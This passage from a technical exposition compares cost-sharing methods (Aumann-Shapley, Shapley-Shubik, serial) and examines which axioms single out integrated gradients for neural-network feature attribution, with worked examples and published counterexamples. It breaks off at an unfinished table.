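- Demand monotonicity: a user who asks for more, while the others ask for the same as before, does not pay less.
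- Upper bound for homogeneous goods: no user pays more than it would cost to serve everyone if all n users had that user's demand.
- Average-cost pricing for homogeneous goods: everyone pays the same price per unit. For attributions, this is proportionality.

Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, illustrates scale invariance with a good sold by weight, where the shares shouldn't depend on whether we count in kilos or tons. Affine scale invariance extends this to changes of the zero point, which is necessary for models because their baselines can be anything. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of temperature, which should get the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

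Demand monotonicity requires that a town's water bill not fall when the town orders more water. Otherwise, the town would have an incentive to order water it didn't need and pour it away.

Average-cost pricing can make small users pay for large ones, even though it seems fair because each unit costs as much to supply as any other. Suppose three towns ask for 1, 2 and 4 units, and the cost is the square of the total. The cost is 49, or 7 per unit, so the towns pay 7, 14 and 28. If the third town raises its request to 10 units, the price rises to 13 per unit. The smallest town's bill nearly doubles, although it still takes one unit. The upper bound would limit this bill to 9, the cost of serving three towns of that size.

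### Serial cost sharing

Serial cost sharing protects small users more fully. *Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992) proposed it for a single good. The user with the smallest demand q₁ pays 1/n of the cost of supplying nq₁. The user with the next smallest demand q₂ pays the same amount plus 1/(n − 1) of the extra cost of raising output from nq₁ to q₁ + (n − 1)q₂, and so on up to the largest demand.

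With demands of 1, 2 and 4, the three towns first share the cost of 3 units, which is 9, and pay 3 each. The two larger towns then share the extra cost of going from 3 units to 5, which is 16, and pay 8 more each. The largest town alone pays the remaining 24. The bills are 3, 11 and 35. If the largest town asks for 10 units instead of 4, its bill rises to 155, but the others still pay 3 and 11.

Friedman and Moulin extended the method to cover goods of different kinds. They used the serial path, on which the quantities of all goods rise together and each stops when it reaches the amount demanded.

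### Three pairs that work

Friedman and Moulin's theorem concerns methods that satisfy additivity and dummy.

| Further axioms | Methods that remain |
|---|---|
| scale invariance and demand monotonicity | random-order methods |
| demand monotonicity and the upper bound | serial cost sharing |
| scale invariance and average-cost pricing | Aumann-Shapley |
| any other combination of two or more | none |

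Symmetry then narrows the random-order methods down to Shapley-Shubik.

Similar characterisations of Aumann-Shapley appeared earlier. Louis Billera and David Heath, in *Allocation of Shared Costs* (1982), and Mirman and Tauman, in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices* (1982), looked for prices per unit that exactly cover a joint cost. They required additivity, non-negative prices, prices that adjust to changes of unit, and equal prices for goods with the same effect on the cost. The last two correspond to scale invariance and average-cost pricing. Friedman and Moulin added a comparison with rival methods, showing which properties each method cannot satisfy.

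### A cube, three ways

The function (x₁ + x₂)³ shows most of the differences between the methods. At (5, 1), the cost is 216. On the serial path, both demands first rise to 1, which adds a cost of 8, split equally as 4 each. Then x₁ rises alone to 5, and the remaining 208 is assigned to x₁.

| Method | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Share of x₂ after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | 180 | 36 | 36 |
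| Shapley-Shubik | 170 | 46 | 46 |
| Serial | 212 | 4 | 36 |

Only Aumann-Shapley charges both users the same price, 36 per unit. Shapley-Shubik charges 34 per unit of x₁ and 46 per unit of x₂.

The upper bound for x₂ is 8, the cost of two demands of 1. The serial share of 4 is below it, but the other two methods charge more than four times the bound.

For the last column, we measure x₂ in fifths of a unit, so that both inputs equal 5. The serial path then becomes the straight line, as in the earlier example with half-units, and the serial shares change from 212 and 4 to 180 and 36. Only the serial method fails this test of scale invariance.

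All three methods satisfy demand monotonicity on the cube. If x₂ rises from 1 to 2, its share rises to 98 under Aumann-Shapley, 113 under Shapley-Shubik and 32 under serial cost sharing. Aumann-Shapley can violate the axiom only when goods affect the cost in different ways. When goods are homogeneous, a user who asks for more pays a larger fraction of a cost that is at least as high as before.

### When asking for more costs less

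One such function is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of the two demands, which might describe a product that needs one unit of each of two ingredients. If x₂ stays at 1 and x₁ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the Aumann-Shapley share of x₁ drops from the full 0.9 to 0, because the smaller value all along the straight line changes from x₁ to x₂. Under Shapley-Shubik, the share of x₁ rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

The problem doesn't come from the kink in this function. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, takes a smoother example from Friedman and Moulin, x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂). These are the shares of x₁ when x₂ = 1:

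| x₁ | Function | Aumann-Shapley | Shapley-Shubik | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.650 |

As x₁ rises from 1 to 9 with x₂ fixed at 1, the function keeps rising, but the Aumann-Shapley share of x₁ falls. Raising x₁ tilts the straight line along which the method averages the slope in x₁. That slope is 1/4 everywhere on the line to (1, 1) but only 1/100 everywhere on the line to (9, 1), so the share is 1 × 1/4 = 0.25 at the first point and 9 × 1/100 = 0.09 at the second.

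On each path that Shapley-Shubik uses, x₁ changes in a single step while the other features stay fixed. Chen points out that when x₁ increases, the new step contains the old one and extends it. So if f never decreases as x₁ increases, the share attributed to x₁ never decreases either.

The February 2020 preprint by Sundararajan and Najmi gives the Shapley-Shubik attributions of the minimum at (5, 1) as 2.5 and −1.5, but the correct values are 1/2 each. Leaving an absent feature out of the minimum, instead of setting it to 0, produces the mistaken figures. Then x₁ alone is worth 5, x₂ alone is worth 1, and both together are worth 1. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 and x₂ (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5.

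### Why each pair leaves so little

With two features, short arguments show where the three characterisations come from. They use the earlier result that every additive method that satisfies dummy and gives non-negative shares is an average of attributions along monotone paths.

Demand monotonicity can also prevent a share from rising. Suppose a cost function f rises with x₁ by at most one per unit and does not change with x₁ once x₁ reaches 1. We can find a second cost function g such that f + g equals min(x₁, 1) plus a function of x₂ alone. The share of f + g assigned to x₁ must then be exactly 1 whenever x₁ is at least 1. If we raise x₁ from 1 to 2, its shares of f and g still add up to 1. Demand monotonicity prevents either share from falling, so both must stay the same.

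Increasing x₁ beyond 1 therefore can't change the credit x₁ receives for rising from 0 to 1. In terms of paths, x₂ must take the same values, with the same frequencies across all the paths, while x₁ rises from 0 to 1, whatever x₁'s final value. The straight line breaks this rule because when x₁ passes 0.5, x₂ is at 0.5 on the line to (1, 1) but at 0.25 on the line to (2, 1).

Scale invariance also allows the values of x₂ to depend only on the fraction of its distance that x₁ has covered. When x₁ is at 0.5, it has covered half the distance to 1 or a twentieth of the distance to 10, and demand monotonicity requires the same values of x₂ in both cases. The values of x₂ must therefore have the same frequencies at every stage of x₁'s movement, and the same holds with the features exchanged.

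One strip of the box contains the points where x₁ has moved less than 1% of the way from its start to its end. The fraction of paths inside this strip must be the same at every level of x₂ between x₂'s start and end, so no path leaves the strip between those levels. The same is true for strips of any width, so x₁ can move only before x₂ starts or after x₂ finishes. Only the random-order methods meet this condition.

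Combining demand monotonicity with the upper bound instead gives serial cost sharing. Suppose the demands are (5, 1) and the cost is zero up to a total of 2, after which it rises by one per unit. The upper bound for x₂ is the cost of two units, which is zero. So x₂ must not increase after the total reaches 2, and every path must pass through (1, 1). In general, every path must pass through the point where both features equal the smaller demand.

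On the way to (0.4, 1), for example, x₂ is at most 0.4 while x₁ is moving. By demand monotonicity, x₂ must also be at most 0.4 while x₁ covers its first 0.4 on the way to (1, 1). This holds for any value in place of 0.4, so x₂ never gets ahead of x₁. By the same reasoning x₁ never gets ahead of x₂, so the two rise together.

Scale invariance and average-cost pricing lead to Aumann-Shapley through the weighted sums in its uniqueness proof. Scale invariance lets us measure x₁ in half-units, which turns (2x₁ + x₂)³ into the cube of a plain sum. At (1, 1), the demands are then 2 and 1, so average-cost pricing divides the 27 into 18 and 9, just as symmetry between pieces did. The rest of the earlier proof is unchanged.

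### Why the other pairs fail

The cube already shows that average-cost pricing contradicts the upper bound, since x₂ would have to pay 36 and at most 8.

Scale invariance contradicts the upper bound. The upper bound forces every path to (5, 1) through (1, 1), where x₁ is at a fifth of its final value and x₂ has reached its final value. It also forces every path to (1, 5) through (1, 1), where x₁ has reached its final value and x₂ is at a fifth of its own. Scale invariance requires the paths to both endpoints to cover the same fractions, so each path would have to pass through both combinations, which no monotone path can do.

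Demand monotonicity contradicts average-cost pricing on the function min(x₁ + x₂, 1), a cost that grows with the total up to 1 and then stays constant. Average-cost pricing assigns x₁ a share of 1/2 at (1, 1) and 2/3 at (2, 1). But the function doesn't change as x₁ rises beyond 1, so by the argument above the share of x₁ must stay the same. Demand monotonicity is violated on the companion function g = max(0, min(x₁, 1) + x₂ − 1), where the share of x₁ has to fall from 1/2 to 1/3 as x₁ rises from 1 to 2, although g never decreases.

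Some of these functions have kinks, but the contradictions remain if we smooth the kinks slightly. The conflict holds for every additive method that satisfies the dummy axiom, so no choice of paths could give proportional attributions that also satisfy demand monotonicity.

### Giving up additivity instead

One could also drop additivity to keep more of the four properties. Koster examines the Moulin-Shenker rule, a different extension of serial cost sharing that satisfies both scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Its path depends on the cost function. At each moment, everyone whose demand is unmet pays at the same rate, so the quantities of goods that are cheap to supply rise faster.

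For the cube at (5, 1), both goods cost the same per unit, so their quantities rise together and the shares are 212 and 4. If we measure x₂ in fifths of a unit, each new unit costs a fifth as much and x₂ rises five times as fast, so the shares are still 212 and 4.

Koster proves that, under some regularity conditions, this rule is the only scale-invariant one that allows users to settle in stages. If everyone owes the same amount after part of the demand has been met, we can divide the remaining cost as a separate problem and add each user's share to that amount.

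But the shares then depend on how we group the bills. Suppose two towns with demands (2, 1) receive one bill of (x₁ + x₂)², which is 9, and another of 3x₂, which is 3. The rule divides the first into 7 and 2 and charges all of the second to the second town, for totals of 7 and 5. If the supplier instead sends a single bill for 12, the towns pay about 5.24 and 6.76. (Koster's definition requires slopes above zero, so these figures are limiting values.) Likewise, the attributions for a forest of decision trees would depend on whether we applied the rule to each tree or to the whole forest.

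### From bills to models

The theorem covers functions whose output never decreases as an input increases, and extending it to models in general is a separate problem. Even for a model that meets this condition, some of the reasons for using the four axioms to split bills don't apply to feature attributions.

Affine scale invariance matters more when features have no common unit, as with income and years in a job. Serial cost sharing makes more sense for features that share a unit, such as a household's debts on several accounts.

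The axiom doesn't cover every change of scale, though. A stronger property, ordinality, also requires the shares to stay the same when we replace a feature by its logarithm or its square. Koster reports that Shapley-Shubik has this property and Aumann-Shapley does not. If we record x₁² instead of x₁, the function x₁²x₂ becomes a simple product, and the Aumann-Shapley share of x₁ at (1, 1) falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Data scientists often take the logarithm of income before they train a model, so income's share can depend on whether they treat this step as part of the model.

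The upper bound loses most of its purpose. It protects modest users from greedy ones, and a credit score has neither.

Proportionality remains attractive when a model adds up features of the same kind. Suppose a risk score is the cube of the number of late payments, and a borrower has five on one card and one on another. Shapley-Shubik gives the first card 170 of the 216 points. If the bank lists every late payment as a separate feature, each of the six gets 36 points, and the first card's total becomes 180. Aumann-Shapley gives the first card 180 either way, so the result doesn't depend on how the bank groups late payments. Serial cost sharing is the most sensitive of the three, as the first card's total falls from 212 to 180.

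Chen studies a related requirement for credit models, that each late payment of a more serious kind should get at least as much attribution as each one of a less serious kind. Aumann-Shapley always meets it, but Shapley-Shubik may not. For example, suppose the score is (1.1x₁ + x₂)³, where x₁ counts payments more than two months late and x₂ counts those one to two months late. At (5, 1), Shapley-Shubik gives 44 points to each of the more serious late payments and about 55 to the less serious one. Aumann-Shapley gives about 46 to each of the more serious ones and about 42 to the other.

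Demand monotonicity now matters for comparing explanations rather than for incentives, since an applicant gains from a higher score, not from a higher attribution. If two applicants differ only in income, and the richer one has a higher score but a lower attribution for income, a reader could easily conclude that the extra income did harm. Chen similarly argues that when a borrower misses another payment, the attribution for missed payments should rise because they caused the change.

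Chen also doubts that demand monotonicity is always necessary, but the example is weak. The probability of default is the smaller of 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.3, and the attributions at (1, 1) are 0.2 and 0.1. Chen suggests that an equal split of 0.15 each might be reasonable at (2, 2), where the ceiling applies, and counts this as a violation of the axiom. But the axiom only compares inputs that differ in one feature, and these two inputs differ in both.

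Chen's practical suggestion of using the earlier input as the baseline is a better way to explain a change over time. For the minimum, moving from (0.9, 1) to (1.1, 1) raises the output by 0.1. Only x₁ changes, so every path method attributes the whole 0.1 to it. Aumann-Shapley misleads here only if we compare two attributions computed from a zero baseline.

Whether a method satisfies demand monotonicity also depends on the set function. Sundararajan and Najmi show that SHAP's conditional expectation can violate it. In their example, the model is 100x₁ + x₂, and the cases (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. When x₂ rises from 0 to 1 with x₁ at 1, the output rises by 1, but the attribution of x₂ falls from about 16 to about −8. Averaging over random baselines, by contrast, preserves demand monotonicity.

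Even with a fixed baseline, the axiom guarantees nothing when several features change at once. Suppose the lender adds 300 points if income is high and the applicant has at least two credits in total for savings and job history. With one credit for each, all three features are necessary and get 100 points each. A second credit for savings raises the attribution of savings to 150 and lowers that of job history to 0. If the applicant then gets a second credit for job history, both attributions become 50. Both features have improved and the score is the same, but each attribution has fallen from 100 to 50.

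In *On Demand Responsiveness in Additive Cost Sharing*, Moulin and Sprumont (2004) study group monotonicity, the condition that users who all raise their demands can't all pay less. Neither Shapley-Shubik nor Aumann-Shapley satisfies it. Serial cost sharing does, but its attributions depend on the units in which demands are measured.

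## Do the uniqueness theorems for Aumann-Shapley carry over to integrated gradients?

The uniqueness theorems for Aumann-Shapley assume that costs never fall as demands rise, so they don't apply directly to neural networks. Researchers at Google claimed in 2017 and again in 2020 that the results carry over anyway. Several of these claims are false as stated, but adding one axiom makes the most important one true.

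### Adding up slopes along a line

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which gives feature i the attribution

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ') ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x' + t(x − x')) dt.

This is the diagonal formula of the Aumann-Shapley method, except that f is the output of a network and the baseline x' can be any input, not only zero. Sun and Sundararajan had already allowed nonzero baselines in 2011, so only the application to deep networks was new. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. The attributions then add up to roughly the output itself, and the reader can mostly ignore the baseline.

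A simpler method would multiply each feature's value by the slope of f at the input, but this fails when the output levels off. For example, f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the simpler method gives x no credit for the rise. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 1/2, by the distance of 2, so x gets the full credit of 1.

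In practice, we replace the integral with a sum over m equal steps:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ') × (1/m) × Σ ∂ᵢf(x' + (k/m)(x − x')), for k from 1 to m.

Standard software finds the slopes for all the features at once by working backwards through the network, so each step takes a single call. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. By comparison, a single ordering of the features in Shapley-Shubik takes 10,000 calls for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

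They also advise checking that the attributions add up to roughly f(x) − f(x'), and using more steps if they don't. For x₁²x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the sum should be 1.

| Steps | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.718 | 0.359 | 1.076 |
| 100 | 0.677 | 0.338 | 1.015 |
| 300 | 0.670 | 0.335 | 1.005 |
| exact | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |

All the sums are too high because the formula takes the slope at the end of each step, and this function's slope increases along the line. Taking the slope at the middle of each step gives a sum of 0.9994 with only 20 steps.

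The check can miss errors that cancel. For x₁² − x₂² between the same two points, the correct attributions are 1 and −1. A single step gives 2 and −2, which also add up to the correct total of 0.

### Kinks on the path

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph has a kink at zero, so it has no slope there. Sundararajan and colleagues claim that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x') as long as f is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere.

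Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this isn't enough. The Cantor staircase is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. They prove efficiency under two stronger conditions. The output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved, which holds for ReLU networks, and f has a slope at almost every point of the path itself.

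The condition on the path can fail even for simple networks. The function max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, and the straight path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) lies entirely on that kink, so integrated gradients is undefined for this input. Software may still return an answer, but the answer can depend on how the function is written. If the software takes the slope of the ReLU at zero to be zero, a common convention, then x₂ gets all the credit when the function is written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and x₁ gets it all when the same function is written as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

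### What the 2017 paper claimed

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they couldn't find an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a bad model. One common test removes the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score drops. But the score may drop only because the training data contained no images damaged in this way.

Their argument for integrated gradients makes two claims:

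- Path methods are the only methods that satisfy efficiency, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance.
- Integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

Implementation invariance means that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Every method that depends only on f has this property. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation lack it because they work through the network layer by layer.

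The paper acknowledges that Shapley-Shubik, which averages over several paths, also satisfies all these axioms. "Path methods" in the first claim must therefore include averages of path methods, or Shapley-Shubik would be a counterexample. The two methods disagree on the smaller of two features, and the paper calls the choice there "somewhat subjective". It objects to Shapley-Shubik's computing time and to the strange inputs at the corners of the box.

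### A path that goes round the square

Sundararajan and colleagues cite Friedman's 2004 theorem for their claim about path methods. They argue that the theorem applies because cost sharing is the same problem as attribution with a zero baseline.

Lundstrom and colleagues show important differences between cost sharing and feature attribution. Friedman's cost functions never decrease, and his cost shares are never negative. A network's output can be lower at the input than at the baseline, and then at least one attribution has to be negative. Attribution methods therefore can't require every attribution to be nonnegative, and without that requirement, paths along which a feature's value reverses direction are allowed.

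Consider a path that goes once round the unit square and then on to (1, 1). It visits (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), in that order. For f = x₁x₂, it gives these credits:

| Leg | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
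| total | −1 | 2 |

This method satisfies efficiency, dummy and linearity, because the proofs for path methods work for any path. But x₁x₂ never falls when either feature rises, so every monotone path gives both features a credit of zero or more. An average of monotone paths therefore can't give x₁ a credit of −1, so the claim is false.

Lundstrom and colleagues use a shorter path for their own counterexample, from (0, 0) up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). For the function x₁x₂, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets −1, although the output is 0 at both ends. One might object that x₂ should get nothing because its input equals its baseline. The longer path round the square avoids this objection because both inputs differ from their baselines.

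We can also stretch a path that goes round the square to fit any other baseline and input, which makes the method affine scale invariant. In *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan made a similar claim with affine scale invariance added to the axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues use a path of this kind to refute it.

Adding symmetry doesn't make the claim true either. Twice the Aumann-Shapley attribution minus the Shapley-Shubik attribution satisfies all four axioms and affine scale invariance, because both methods do and the weights 2 and −1 add up to one. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), this combination attributes 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 to x₁, but averages of monotone paths that satisfy symmetry can only attribute between 1/2 and 2/3 to it. For x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂) at (9, 1), the combination attributes 0.18 − 0.45 = −0.27 to x₁, even though this function never decreases as x₁ increases.

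Paths that turn back are useful for attributing a network's output to its internal neurons. While the input moves along the straight line, a neuron's value can rise and then fall. Lundstrom and colleagues note that conductance, a method for making such attributions, follows these paths.

### The missing axiom

To repair the claim, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if f never falls along any monotone path from baseline to input. In the lender's case, the score never falls as income, savings or job history moves towards the applicant's values, so none of their three attributions may be negative. The path round the square violates the axiom by giving x₁ a credit of −1.

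With this axiom, Friedman's theorem carries over. When the model has continuous slopes and the baseline is fixed, a method satisfies efficiency, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. The weights on the paths can again depend on the input but not on the model.

Linearity makes the axiom much stronger. By itself, the axiom applies only to functions that never fall, and few networks are like that. For example, x₁x₂ − 2x₂ falls as x₂ rises from 0 to 1. Adding 2x₂ gives x₁x₂, which never falls. Dummy and efficiency already determine the attributions for 2x₂, so by linearity any limit on the attributions for x₁x₂ also limits those for the original function.

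The proof uses the same idea and first shows that the attributions depend only on the values of f inside the box. If two models agree in the box, their difference is zero there, so both the difference and its negative are non-decreasing. By non-decreasing positivity, neither can have a negative attribution, so by linearity all the attributions of the difference are zero. The two models therefore get the same attributions, again by linearity.

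Next, the proof moves the baseline to zero and reverses any feature whose input is below its baseline, so that every feature increases from baseline to input. It then adds to f a linear function c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, steep enough that the sum never decreases in any feature. Such a function exists because f's partial derivatives are continuous and therefore bounded on a closed box. Subtracting the sum's value at the baseline gives a cost function, and the new axiom ensures that its attributions are non-negative. By Friedman's theorem, they can therefore be expressed as an average over monotone paths.

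Finally, the proof removes the linear function. Dummy and efficiency require that feature i get cᵢxᵢ from this function, and every monotone path also gives feature i cᵢxᵢ. Subtracting cᵢxᵢ from both sides shows that the attribution for f equals the average over paths for f.

ReLU networks need a further argument because their slopes jump at the kinks. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the kinks take up no volume in the box. They extend the theorem to any ReLU network for which the method is defined, provided that almost all of the method's paths spend no time on kinks. Integrated gradients fails this condition for max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) because its whole path lies on the kink.

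The proof approximates the slope of f in feature i from below, using the slopes of smooth functions. The difference between f and such a function never falls as feature i rises, so by non-decreasing positivity, feature i must get at least as much attribution from f as from the smooth function. (The difference may still fall as other features rise, but adding linear terms in those features corrects this without changing feature i's attribution.) Approximations from above give the opposite inequality. Both bounds approach the average over paths, so the attribution must equal it.

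Not everyone would accept non-decreasing positivity. Sundararajan and Najmi call it "intuitively reasonable" to give a negative attribution to the smaller feature in min(x₁, x₂), since one can think of that feature as holding the minimum down. They miscalculated their figure of −1.5, but a reader who shares the intuition would have to reject the axiom, because the minimum never falls as either feature rises.

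### What is still open without it

Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture that, without non-decreasing positivity, the methods that satisfy efficiency, linearity and dummy are the averages of path methods whose paths may turn back but have an upper limit on their length.

They include the limit because some averages over longer and longer paths don't exist. In their example, a path circles the unit square 2 times with probability 1/2, 4 times with probability 1/4, 8 times with probability 1/8, and so on, and then follows the diagonal. The direction of circling alternates from one case to the next. For x₁x₂, each new term in the average therefore raises or lowers the share of x₁ by about 1, so the sum doesn't converge.

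Twice Aumann-Shapley minus Shapley-Shubik fits the conjecture. It is the average, over all orders of the edges, of the attributions from paths that follow the diagonal to the input, return to the baseline along the edges, and follow the diagonal again.

For smooth models, however, the conjecture needs another condition. Suppose there are two features, and fix a point in the box. Let M be the rate at which the slope of f in x₁ changes with x₂ at that point. Add M to the integrated-gradients attribution of x₁ and subtract it from that of x₂. This method satisfies all three axioms because the sum of the attributions is unchanged, M is linear in f, and M is zero if f ignores either feature.

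No average over paths of limited length can match this method. On any path, the attribution to x₁ is at most the path's length times the steepest slope in x₁. A function with fine, shallow ripples can have tiny slopes everywhere and still have a large M at the chosen point. The method then gives x₁ a large attribution, while any such average gives it almost none.

One could exclude such methods by requiring that small slopes lead to small attributions. Non-decreasing positivity already implies this when the other three axioms hold, but a version of the conjecture might be true under a weaker condition.

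### Symmetry doesn't force a straight line

The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. For the proof, it assumes that two features have different values at some point on a path and looks for a symmetric function that gives them unequal attributions.

The product x₁x₂ does not always distinguish a curved path from the straight one. On a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the share of x₁ is the area under the path and the share of x₂ is the area above it. An S-shaped path that crosses the diagonal can divide the unit square into two equal areas, which gives the same shares as the straight path.

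The proof uses a stretch of the path where the two features differ, from the point where both equal a to the point where both equal b. Let g(z) be 0 for z below a, z − a between a and b, and b − a above b. The function g(x₁)g(x₂) is symmetric and changes only on this stretch of the path. The feature that lags behind increases while the other is higher, so it gets more than half of the credit, which violates symmetry. Lerma and Lucas use this function to replace the one in the original proof, which has two conflicting values wherever one feature is below a and the other is above b.

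The original proof covers only a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. Symmetry doesn't constrain features with different input values, so it can't force them to move together in proportion. Lerma and Lucas prove that if the path is smooth and every feature moves steadily in one direction, features with equal baselines and equal inputs must keep equal values along the whole path. They also show that other features can move differently.

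Their counterexample is a path that is straight when the two features have equal baselines and equal inputs, and usually curved otherwise. The path isn't always monotone, although they describe it that way. From (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ falls to about −0.56 before rising to 1.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a path without this flaw. If feature i moves a distance dᵢ from its baseline xᵢ', its value at time t is xᵢ' + dᵢ t^(dᵢ²). Starting from (0, 0), the path to (1, 1) is a straight line, but the path to (2, 1) is the curve (2t⁴, t). For the function x₁x₂, this curve gives attributions of 1.6 and 0.4, while integrated gradients gives 1 and 1.

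These paths are artificial, and Lerma and Lucas see no reason to use theirs in practice. But the path of serial cost sharing, which economists had studied long before 2017, is also a counterexample. Along this path, all features move at the same speed until each reaches its input value. Two features with equal baselines and equal inputs therefore stay equal along the whole path, and any symmetric function gives them equal attributions. For the function x₁x₂, the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) gives x₁ an attribution of 1.5 and x₂ an attribution of 0.5.

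Suppose the input is a photograph and the baseline is black. Along the straight line, every pixel brightens in proportion to its final brightness. Along the serial path, all pixels brighten at the same rate and each stops at its final brightness, so the dark areas finish first. Both paths satisfy symmetry, because pixels with the same final brightness stay equal throughout. The usual objection to the serial path, that it depends on the units of measurement, is weaker here because all pixels have the same unit.

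*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) applies the same reasoning to a path that adapts to the model. It proves that interchangeable features get equal attributions on any path that keeps their values equal. But attributions generally don't satisfy linearity when the path depends on the model.

The original claim still appears in recent work. In a July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey write that the 2017 axioms single out integrated gradients "within the attribution classes considered in the cited papers". This qualification doesn't help if the class is single monotone paths, because the serial path belongs to that class and satisfies every axiom on their list. They add that each such result fixes the path in advance, but that would leave nothing for the axioms to single out. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the claim for single monotone paths by adding affine scale invariance to the axioms.

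### The attempt to reduce attribution to cost sharing

In 2020, Sundararajan and Najmi instead tried to turn every attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems, so that any uniqueness theorem for Aumann-Shapley would automatically apply to integrated gradients.

Their reduction assumes that the method satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance and that f has bounded slopes. Affine scale invariance lets them move the baseline to zero and make all the input values non-negative. They then add the same multiple of every feature to f, large enough that the result never decreases as any feature increases. For x₁x₂ − 2x₂ on the unit square, they would add 2x₁ + 2x₂ and get x₁x₂ + 2x₁. Both x₁x₂ + 2x₁ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ are cost functions, and by linearity the attributions for f are those for the first minus those for the second.

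The argument is correct up to this point, but it does not follow that the attributions for the two cost functions are cost shares. Cost shares must be non-negative, and neither linearity nor affine scale invariance guarantees that the attributions are.

Lundstrom and colleagues refute the reduction with a method for functions of one feature. It attributes f(x') − f(x) to that feature, which is the right amount with the wrong sign, and it satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance. If f(x) = x and the feature rises from 0 to 1, the attribution is −1. For any cost function, the method gives zero or less. Valid cost shares can't be negative, so the only ones this method produces are zero, and −1 can't be the difference between two of them.

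The reduction was meant to prove that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, proportionality and symmetry. This corollary is also false as printed, because its list of axioms leaves out efficiency. The wrong-sign method satisfies every axiom on the list, and so does a method that assigns zero to every feature.

The omission of efficiency is probably an oversight. Sundararajan and Najmi include it in the cost-sharing theorem they quote for Shapley-Shubik, and elsewhere they describe it as part of what attribution means. If we restore it, the wrong-sign method no longer qualifies. The counterexample therefore refutes the reduction and the corollary as printed, but not the corollary with efficiency added.

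Even the path round the square satisfies the literal statement of the reduction with efficiency and dummy added. That path gives x₁x₂ the attributions −1 and 2. We can write x₁x₂ as the cost function x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ minus the cost function x₁ + x₂. The path gives the first the attributions 0 and 3, and the second 1 and 1. These shares are all non-negative, and subtracting the second pair from the first gives −1 and 2, as the reduction requires.

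But the method still gives a negative share for x₁x₂, which is itself a cost function, so theorems about cost-sharing methods don't apply to the method. Those theorems require non-negative shares for every cost function, not just for two suitable ones. Non-decreasing positivity guarantees this, and Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the reduction holds with this axiom.

Sundararajan and Najmi's parallel result for Shapley-Shubik also omits efficiency, but it depends less on a separate positivity axiom because it includes demand monotonicity. If a feature gets zero attribution at its baseline and f never decreases as the feature increases, demand monotonicity keeps the attribution from becoming negative as the feature rises above the baseline.

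For integrated gradients, the corollary with efficiency restored holds at least for polynomials, even without non-decreasing positivity. The earlier calculation that built x₁²x₂ from powers of weighted sums used only linearity, dummy, efficiency, scale invariance and proportionality, and the same method works for any polynomial. The path round the square violates proportionality, so it is not a counterexample. For (x₁ + x₂)² at (1, 1), it gives −1 and 5, while proportionality requires 2 and 2.

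Networks generally don't compute polynomials, but polynomials can approximate smooth networks as closely as we like. To extend the result to networks, we need to know that a small change in the slopes of f can't cause a large change in the attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi mention "minor technical conditions" without stating them. Non-decreasing positivity is sufficient, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later used it with efficiency to complete the proof.

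## Which axioms are now known to single out integrated gradients?

In a paper published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in May 2025, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients. In each set, Shapley-Shubik satisfies every axiom but one, and that axiom distinguishes it from integrated gradients.

| Methods considered | Axioms | Condition that Shapley-Shubik fails |
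|---|---|---|
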